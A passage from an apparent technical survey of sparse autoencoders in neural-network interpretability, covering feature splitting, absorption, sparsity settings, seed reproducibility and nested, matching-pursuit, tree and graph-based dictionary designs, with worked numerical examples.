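In all of these experiments, the researchers already knew what structure they were looking for and fitted a map to it, so they didn't need an unsupervised tool to find it. An SAE has to find features without being given a list of them.

Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned a bracket language, a simple fragment of English or a language of arithmetic expressions. The arithmetic language puts each operator before its arguments, so "+ × 2 3" needs one more expression to be complete. One latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed. In the English fragment, the researchers found latents for every part of speech.

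Finding them depended heavily on the settings. For the English fragment, the researchers replaced the transformer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and counted how often the output was still grammatical. When the SAE kept a fixed number of latents active, the average share of grammatical outputs ranged from 0.4 to 92 percent, depending on how they normalized the data. When a penalty kept the latents sparse, as in Bereska and colleagues' objective, the average was never much above 1 percent.

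The latents that matched the grammar also had no effect on the output. Menon and colleagues set the "one more expression" latent to its maximum, to zero and to the negative of its maximum. In each of the four examples they report, the transformer still produced exactly the number of expressions the input required. More than 99 percent of its output was valid, so it must have kept some form of count, but later layers evidently did not depend on this latent for it. The latent for adjectives had no visible effect either.

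The researchers then added a term to the training objective that rewards latents for having predictable effects. If l₁ and l₂ are the latents for two tokens and g computes the transformer's output from them, the term penalizes the difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

for random λ between 0 and 1. With this term, changing the adjective latent shifted the output in the expected way, although more of the output became ungrammatical. The method worked for adjectives, verbs and adverbs but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. Menon and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The term rewards g for being linear, and in this grammar an adjective always allows the same words to follow, while what can follow a noun depends on whether it is a subject or an object. The transformer needs attention to work that out, and attention is highly nonlinear.

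A later test also found no benefit from an SAE. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tries to recover, from a transformer's activity, the probabilities with which a hidden process moves between its states. It measures error as the relative entropy between the true and recovered probabilities.

| Difficulty | Raw activity | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.258 |
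| Hard | 0.360 | 0.416 |

The experiment used only one SAE design, chosen in advance. Another might have done better, given how sensitive Menon and colleagues found SAEs to be.

### Categories inside categories

The random hierarchy model describes how wholes divide into parts. But a "scientist" latent that splits into Einstein and Turing follows a hierarchy of kinds, and a grammar of parts cannot show whether such a split is correct. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) proposes a model for kinds. It treats data as randomly occupied points on a high-dimensional grid, where neighboring points form clusters. At a critical density, there are clusters of all sizes, and large clusters contain smaller ones with the same statistical properties. Brill suggests that feature splitting may reflect real clusters within clusters, in which case a larger dictionary would reveal structure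 already in the data.

Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, turned this model into a dataset whose true hierarchy is known. They start with separate points and join them in random order. Each merge of two groups creates a new category that contains both. Every category has a random value, and for each point the network has to predict the sum of the values of all the categories containing it, divided by the square root of the number of those categories.

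The trained networks predicted these numbers well, and a linear map recovered the values of individual categories more accurately from the networks' activity than from the raw input. Large categories were easier to recover than small ones, but the networks' activity had a smaller advantage over the raw input for large categories, probably because a point's position already reveals its broad category.

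The layers showed no progression from fine to coarse or the reverse. In Cagnetta and Wyart's convolutional networks, each layer corresponded to a level of the tree, but the researchers had designed the layers to match it. Depth is therefore not a generally reliable scale for interpreting a network. Brill and Carlson have not yet tested whether SAEs recover their categories, and they did not intervene on the activity to find out whether the networks use them.

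*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs more directly, without a network. It generates artificial activity from thousands of known features, with a hierarchy, correlations and superposition built in. One kind of SAE, which chooses its latents by matching pursuit, exploited the interference between overlapping features to achieve better reconstruction without learning the true features.

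### What carries over to natural data

Failures on synthetic data probably carry over to language models better than successes do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because every feature in it is a direction by construction. A method that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail when features are less tidy. Menon and colleagues similarly expect SAEs for larger models to find some latents with no causal role. They also point out that the variety of natural text makes individual features harder to identify than in their small languages, though restricting the data to one task can help.

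The sharp thresholds in the random hierarchy model are less likely to carry over to natural text. They depend on a tree of fixed shape, rules with equal probabilities and expansions that each belong to only one symbol. The last condition often fails in English, where "saw" can be a tool or a past tense. Natural text should therefore have more gradual transitions, and its levels may overlap.

The most direct evidence from large models is for belief states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompts Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that had not been trained on these processes, with a long sequence from a hidden Markov model. A linear map recovered the belief states from the model's activity much better than it recovered random or shuffled ones. For every process except Mess3, the activity also predicted the belief states better than the true next-token probabilities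 did. A map fitted to one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones, so an interpreter could not use the same map for every version.

That experiment still used artificial sequences. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar shapes in Gemma-2-9B, another language model, where the true structure is unknown. The method groups SAE latents and checks whether their combined activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. It found 13 candidate groups. But a group can fill such a shape even if a point's position in it predicts nothing beyond what a single latent does. Position had a highly significant predictive advantage over single latents in three candidates for points near the shape's corners, and in four for points in its interior. The paper calls this preliminary evidence and describes the tests needed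 to confirm it.

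## What happens when the dictionary of features is too large or too small

Unlike in the synthetic experiments, researchers don't know the true features of a language model, but they still have to choose an SAE's dictionary size and sparsity, which determine the scale of its description. Dictionary size limits how many distinctions the SAE can make in total. Sparsity, usually given as L0, the average number of latents active on one token, limits how many it can make at once.

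Reconstruction error doesn't help much in choosing a dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small. As the dictionary grew from 768 latents to 98,304, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Every doubling reduced the error, from 18 percent for the first to 6 percent for the last, so no size stood out as the right one.

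### Two readings of feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, a latent that fires on all punctuation might split into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found such a split in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Instead of one latent for words starting with L, the SAE had one for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l.

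One interpretation is that the larger dictionary captures finer structure already present in the model. For example, a language model has to distinguish commas from question marks because different words follow them. Brill's model of clusters within clusters supports this interpretation. Chanin and colleagues don't consider ordinary feature splitting a problem, since the narrower latents are easy to identify and may suit some purposes better.

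On the other reading, splitting is an artifact of the training objective. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that splitting hides the broad feature the network uses and fills the dictionary with variations on existing features. Leask and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that stores color and shape separately, with three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe it, and two of them are active for any colored shape. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The objective rewards this sparsity, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for blue. An interpreter might conclude that the network treats blue squares and blue circles as unrelated.

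Both readings of the punctuation latents may be true, since the network can distinguish commas from periods and also have a shared punctuation feature that later layers rely on. The split alone isn't evidence against the shared feature, because the objective favors separate latents whether or not that feature exists. An interpreter could test for the shared feature by removing any component the three latents share and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

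### Why the objective favors absorption

A broad latent is no longer needed if narrow latents take over every case it used to cover. If they take over only some of those cases, the broad latent remains but no longer activates on them, which is called feature absorption.

The simplest case has two features, a parent and a child that never occurs without it. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activity for "sand" contains f₁, and the activity for "short" is f₁ + f₂. Two different dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

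| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Directions of the two latents | f₁ and f₂ | f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
| Strengths for "sand" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost for "short" | 2 | √2, or about 1.41 |

The L1 sparsity penalty measures the sum of the strengths. Dividing by √2 keeps the combined direction at length 1. SAE designers usually fix the length because an SAE could otherwise lower its penalty just by using longer directions and smaller strengths. If the features have strengths z₁ and z₂, the penalty is z₁ + z₂ for separate latents and √(z₁² + z₂²) for the combined latent. By Pythagoras's theorem, √(z₁² + z₂²) is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides z₁ and z₂. The hypotenuse is shorter than the other two sides together, so absorption always lowers the penalty.

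The penalty also falls continuously as the second latent takes over a larger share α of the parent's strength. In this example, Jin and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of (1 − α) + √(α² + 1), which is 2 when α is 0, 1.62 when α is one half and 1.41 when α is 1. The penalty therefore immediately pushes an SAE that starts with the correct latents away from them. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the directions, in which case the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

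TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest latents for each token instead of using an L1 penalty. Absorption benefits them too, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

In Chanin and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with four latents recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. The parent was partly absorbed even when the child occurred with it only 95 percent of the time. Its latent still fired when both were present, but at about two-thirds of its normal strength.

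### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activity at the word. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the full activity, to recognize each letter. For each probe, they found the best-matching SAE latent, using several hundred public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

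No SAE's latents matched the probes. In the sparsest SAEs, a letter's latent was usually right when it fired but missed many words. In the least sparse ones, it caught most of the words but also fired on others.

One latent seemed to detect words starting with S and fired on a series of them, but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's confidence that "short" starts with S, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the S direction from it. The model was using the S feature on this word, but the SAE had made that feature part of the latent for "short".

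Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the share of correctly probed words on which none of a letter's main latents fire and one other latent clearly supplies the letter. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for two other language models, including TopK SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has moved the information about the letter to another position in the text.

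Absorption also affects attempts to control the model. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on one for a different letter. With the best SAEs, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Latents from the smaller dictionaries worked better.

### What a blind spot does to a detector

Suppose a company uses one latent to detect requests for dangerous chemicals. The latent fires on 95 percent of such requests in a test set, and the other 5 percent all concern one compound that has its own latent. Someone who asks only about that compound will never trigger the detector, even though the company may find a miss rate of 5 percent acceptable.

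Checking several messages from the same user would catch most random misses, but absorption makes the detector miss the same kind of message every time. The usual way of labeling a latent won't reveal the problem either, because researchers look at the text on which the latent fires most strongly, which excludes the cases it misses. To find these cases, researchers have to start from a list of cases that should activate the latent and look for those that don't.

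The information is still in the model's activity, so a probe on the full activity can catch what a single latent misses. An interpreter could also combine the broad latent with the narrow ones that have absorbed parts of it. Both methods need labeled examples, though one of the main attractions of SAEs was not needing them. Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies try to reduce absorption by changing the objective, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists absorption among the failure modes of SAEs.

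### Larger dictionaries add features and rearrange old ones

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's basic units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added latent contains information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with those already in the smaller SAE, so the same information is counted twice.

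Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified them by how closely their directions matched. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, latents from the larger dictionary with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one usually reduced the error when added to it. They called these novel latents and the rest reconstruction latents. They could swap reconstruction latents for the similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

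Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22 percent higher on inputs where this latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 13 percent higher. Adding all 657 unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. The full larger SAE had an error 18 percent lower than the smaller one, so roughly half of the improvement comes from new information and the rest from describing the same things differently.

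The boundary between new and old latents is somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.7 after looking at the data, and had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact threshold, because adding some latents clearly helped and adding others clearly hurt.

If larger dictionaries only split features, each reconstruction latent in the larger SAE should resemble one broader latent in the smaller SAE. But some resembled several, the way a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent. In these cases the larger SAE had combined features instead of dividing them.

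### Breaking latents into parts

To test whether latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the dictionary of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each of the 49,152 latent directions from about four directions in a new dictionary of 2,304. They then had a language model describe the results.

| Latent | Parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Fame; scientists and their work; German; electricity; astronomy and space; a capital E at the start of a word |
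| Rugby | Ireland; leagues and other sporting topics; an R at the start of a word |
| Android | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

Absorption would be expected to produce the first-letter parts. If the Einstein latent fires in place of a "starts with E" latent, its direction has to include the first-letter feature.

To test the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the parts of one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which is a stronger result. When the researchers replaced the parts with their nearest counterparts from an SAE of similar size, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate.

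The meta-SAE explains 55 percent of the variation among the latent directions. The remaining 45 percent could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of "scientist" and "German" would capture. The parts themselves may not be basic, because they come from a dictionary trained with the same objective, at a size and sparsity the researchers chose.

A small dictionary is therefore incomplete, and a large one contains compounds. Leask and colleagues argue that changing the size of an SAE is unlikely to find canonical units, though they don't rule out that such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. In their tests, the best size for predicting properties such as the sentiment of a review varied by dataset. Larger dictionaries were generally worse for removing one concept without disturbing others.

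Geometry may also limit what extra latents can do. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask which sets an SAE can pick out by requiring certain latents to be active together. In the basic kind of SAE, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a number line, two latents can isolate the numbers between 3 and 4 if one is active above 3 and the other below 4. But latents that must all be active can't select the numbers on both sides of that interval without also selecting the numbers inside it. So if a child concept lies in the middle of its parent, more latents can isolate the child but not the rest of the parent.

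### When too few latents may be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong sparsity setting changes what the latents mean, as well as the balance between a larger error and a simpler description. Researchers have usually treated the setting as a matter of preference.

Suppose two perpendicular features, A and B, each have strength 1. They occur together 80 percent of the time, and each occurs alone 10 percent of the time. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If one latent represents A and the other represents B, the SAE omits one feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.8. If one latent represents A and the other represents the combination A + B, the SAE makes an error only when B occurs alone. The smallest possible squared error on those inputs is 0.5, so the average is 0.05. Minimizing squared error therefore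 strongly favors the second dictionary, which has no latent for B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activity with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered every feature. With L0 set to 5, every latent contained a mixture of features, but the SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore select the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training will move away from it.

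Features that rarely occur together get mixed too, but with a minus sign. A latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. This could help explain why steering a model with SAE latents often gives disappointing results. Strengthening such a latent pushes the model's activity in a direction that may not correspond to anything it encountered in training.

Setting L0 too high also mixes features, though many latents remained correct in the simulation with 50 features. This error is easier to fix than setting L0 too low. The SAE recovered the right features when the researchers began training with L0 at 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they began at 2 and raised it to 11.

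### Looking for the right sparsity

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, but mixing changes the cosine similarities between latents in the dictionary. Suppose two latents should represent perpendicular features, but each also contains 0.3 of a third feature. Their cosine similarity is then 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, instead of zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In their simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0.

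They calculated it for SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta. In both, the average rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point also did best on a benchmark of over 100 tasks, in which a classifier recognizes a property of a text from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse. Leask and colleagues' SAEs had an L0 of about 40. GPT-2 may need fewer active latents than the newer models, but some of the compounds in their large dictionaries could be due to the low L0 instead of the dictionary's size.

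The measure is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. Researchers also have to train a series of SAEs to draw the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the measure alongside other tests, and think it will be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labeled tests may not exist.

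There may be no single best L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that the setting was too low for some features and too high for others. The first-letter test on the same model also suggests that the best L0 varies by feature. The best latents in that test came from SAEs with an L0 between 25 and 100, well below 200, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest settings. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But if features differ this much in how often they occur, one sparsity setting for the whole dictionary is a poor way to choose a scale.

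### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Canonical units would also have to be unique, so two SAEs trained on the same activity should find the same ones. The random seed determines an SAE's initial weights and, in some studies, which data it learns from. Early results supported uniqueness. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94 percent of latents between SAEs of the same size.

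In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between larger TopK SAEs. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if the direction it reads from and the direction it writes to each had a similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small research model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

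Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing description of a latent therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same latent.

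Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active at once. It rose with longer training and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which helps explain the earlier results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a network's activity, but people should not treat it as a list of the features the network really uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent in one SAE had a match in about 75 percent of the others. About half of the latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5 percent.

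Removing the unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. The stable group largely disappeared in SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

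Although the unstable latents differed from seed to seed, together they filled much the same region of the activity space, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but a latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE finds. For features like these, single latents are too fine a description and the plane is the right unit. They caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

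Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 percent. The type of SAE made a bigger difference, as these GPT-2 results show. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
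| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't imply agreement between seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that SAEs can work well without reproducible features.

But agreement between seeds doesn't show that latents are correct. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so independent SAEs may all develop a latent for "starts with S" that doesn't activate on "short". In the table, TopK SAEs also agree more when they are sparser. An interpreter who chose the sparsity by agreement alone would therefore pick a low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found most likely to mix features together.

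## Methods that describe a network at several scales at once

If no dictionary size suits every question, researchers can prepare descriptions at several scales and let each user choose one. Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) tried this with image classifiers in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*. Their networks replaced each image with one of a limited set of learned prototypes, and a gradually increasing penalty reduced the number of prototypes in use. On pictures of clothing, a detailed version had separate prototypes for two kinds of handbag, while a coarse version used a single prototype for shirts, coats and dresses.

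The best level of detail depended on the task and the amount of data. When a new classifier learned to sort the clothes into tops, shoes and other items from one example of each, its accuracy peaked at about 70 percent at an intermediate level. With 50 examples of each, the most detailed version was close to the best.

The researchers then asked 80 people to choose among four versions for this task. Of the 20 who saw the prototypes of the best-performing design, 11 picked the right version. Only 2 of the 20 who saw just a plot of that design's reconstruction error did, fewer than expected by chance. Many people who saw error plots chose the version with the lowest error, which was too detailed. The groups were small, and people who saw the prototypes of a second design did no better than chance. Still, the result suggests that people can choose a scale if they can see what each one distinguishes.

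Peng and colleagues had to save a separate network for each level. Newer kinds of SAE put several levels into one dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their method after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and treats the first m of them as a complete small dictionary, for several values of m. Each of these dictionaries has to rebuild the activity without help from the latents that come after it. The training objective is

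Σₘ ‖x − x′ₘ‖²,

where x′ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, plus a standard term that keeps latents from falling out of use.

The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose that its two features, "starts with S" and the word itself, each have strength 1, and that the small dictionary has only the S latent, while the large one also has a latent for "short". If the two latents stay separate, the small dictionary reconstructs only the S feature, for a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent absorbs the S feature, the S latent does not activate on this word, so the small dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. The large dictionary makes no error in either case. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the total error every time the word appears.

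This protection works only between latents in different groups. If the S latent and the "short" latent both belong to the smallest dictionary, every term in the objective includes both of them, so the objective does not penalize absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They compared them with six other designs on SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs. The closest comparison is with BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

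| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

Matryoshka SAEs were also clearly better than all six alternatives at removing one concept without disturbing others. Most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell. Training took about 50 percent longer. On a small model trained on chess games, where researchers know which features of the board to look for, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage and did slightly worse than the others when many latents were active.

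Despite these gains, simple classifiers trained on the raw activity often match or outperform SAE latents when labeled data are available, according to another SAEBench result cited by Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They also note that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and can vary between training runs.

Nesting can also distort the relations between features at the same level. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests several SAEs on artificial activity with 11 parent features, three of which have three children each. Matryoshka SAEs avoided absorption in some runs, but the directions they learned for children of the same parent pointed partly away from each other, even when the true directions were perpendicular.

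This may happen because the small dictionary has to rebuild inputs that contain children, so its parent latent reconstructs them better if it includes a little of each child. Suppose there are two children, c₁ and c₂, and the parent latent contains 0.1 of each. On an input with the first child, the remainder is 0.9c₁ − 0.1c₂, and on an input with the second it is 0.9c₂ − 0.1c₁. Although c₁ and c₂ are perpendicular, latents that learn these remainders have a cosine similarity of about −0.22, so an interpreter might conclude that the network treats the two children as opposites.

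### Picking one latent at a time

An ordinary SAE computes the strengths of all its latents in one step. A matching-pursuit SAE selects the latent that best matches the activity, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. Signal-processing researchers have used this procedure since 1993.

Suppose the activity is (3, 1) and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: P = (1, 0), Q = (0.6, 0.8) and R = (0, 1). The match between a direction and the activity is their dot product.

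| Step | Remaining activity | Match with P | Match with Q | Match with R | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 1 | P, with strength 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | R, with strength 1 |

Two picks reconstruct the activity exactly. An encoder that chose two latents at once from the first row would pick P and Q, and because they overlap, their sum would overshoot the activity. Matching pursuit seldom uses latents with similar directions together, so it can keep them in its dictionary.

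Each pick reduces the squared error by the square of its strength. In the example, the error falls from 10 to 1 and then to 0, so P accounts for nine-tenths of it. Early picks tend to be coarse because a broad feature often accounts for a large part of the activity. But if an input contained a broad feature with strength 1 and a perpendicular narrow one with strength 3, the narrow one would come first.

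Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this tendency in images of handwritten digits. The latents with the highest average strength looked like clean, complete digits, and the SAE usually picked them in the first few steps. The latents it picked later added individual pen strokes.

Matching-pursuit SAEs also let researchers change the cutoff without retraining, because each extra step reduces the error or leaves it the same. In tests on vision models, TopK SAEs often got worse when using more latents than in training, while matching-pursuit SAEs kept improving.

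On the artificial hierarchy with 11 parents, matching pursuit was the only method that recovered both the levels and the relations within them, as long as siblings were no more than moderately similar. But the data suited the method, because the researchers had made features at different levels perpendicular. Matching pursuit favors such features because what remains after each pick is perpendicular to the latent just picked. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges this bias and warns that the method may fit other kinds of structure poorly.

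The results on a language model are much less favorable to matching pursuit. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents each. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it had more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE, and its latents were harder to interpret. The weakness that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in matching pursuit on artificial activity may partly explain this, and so may the stopping rule. In the artificial test, matching pursuit could keep picking latents until almost nothing was left to reconstruct, so absorption gave it no advantage. On GPT-2 it had a maximum number of picks, and a latent that combines a parent and a child uses one pick instead of two.

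### Trees and false parents

A Matryoshka SAE sorts latents into levels but does not identify which broad latent is the parent of which narrow one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards from coverage, the share of a narrow latent's activations on which the broad latent is also active. Cao and colleagues show that high coverage can be misleading. One latent in their study had no clear meaning but fired on 20 percent of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of almost every narrow latent. Another fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had perfect coverage of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", but only because it also fired weakly on those words.

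They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child latent is active, and use the probe's direction, d*, as the direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent),

so it is high only if both latents point partly towards the concept. The political latent scored low as a child of the time latent, while latents for narrower kinds of time expression scored high.

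In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, each latent has at most one parent and can fire only when that parent does. The objective adds up reconstruction errors level by level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves unused latents to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. To compare designs, the researchers sampled parents and checked whether the parent and child were both among the five latents closest to d*. Tree SAEs produced considerably more pairs that passed this test than Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also had many latents that never fired, which the researchers attribute to the rigid structure.

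This test does not fully separate the network's structure from structure imposed by the method. A Tree SAE's design guarantees high coverage, so coverage is no evidence that the network itself relates the two concepts. The probe is better evidence, but it also depends on the design. It is trained to recognize the tokens on which the child fires, and the child can fire only where the parent does, so the parent's direction will often help the probe whether or not the network relates the two concepts. A stronger test would define the child's concept from labeled text, without using the SAE.

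### Latents with several parents

A more basic limitation of trees is that each concept can have only one parent, while many concepts belong to more than one broader category. A penguin is both a bird and a swimming animal, and a tree would have to leave out one of these relations. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph in which a latent can have any number of parents, including none.

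The method judges each possible set of parents as a whole, because adding links one at a time would create many false ones. The parents must all be active on most of the tokens where the child is. Their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and more closely than any competing set's does. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The method then uses the graph to adjust the dictionary, returning to the parents any part of a child's direction that belongs to them, and rebuilds the graph from the new dictionary.

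In a test with 24 known features, a third of which had two parents, the graph method found every set of parents. Tree SAE and HSAE each found two of the eight single-parent relations, but none of the eight with two parents, because both designs allow only one parent. On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the graph method left 65 percent of the active latents without links. Of the active latents that had parents, 24 percent had more than one.

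One latent for references to appellants in lawsuits had three parent latents, which fired on the language of appeals, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties to a case. All three parents were active on 91 percent of the tokens where this child latent was active. The child was active on 99 percent of the tokens where all three parents were active, but on at most 38 percent of the tokens where any given parent was, so no single parent would have described it well.

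But a latent that fires almost exactly when three others do could also be a compound, like the "blue square" latent. Shen and colleagues' third requirement is meant to exclude compounds. Here the child reduced the reconstruction error by about 6 percent of the total squared activity, so it was not completely redundant, but that doesn't establish that the network uses the combination as a unit.

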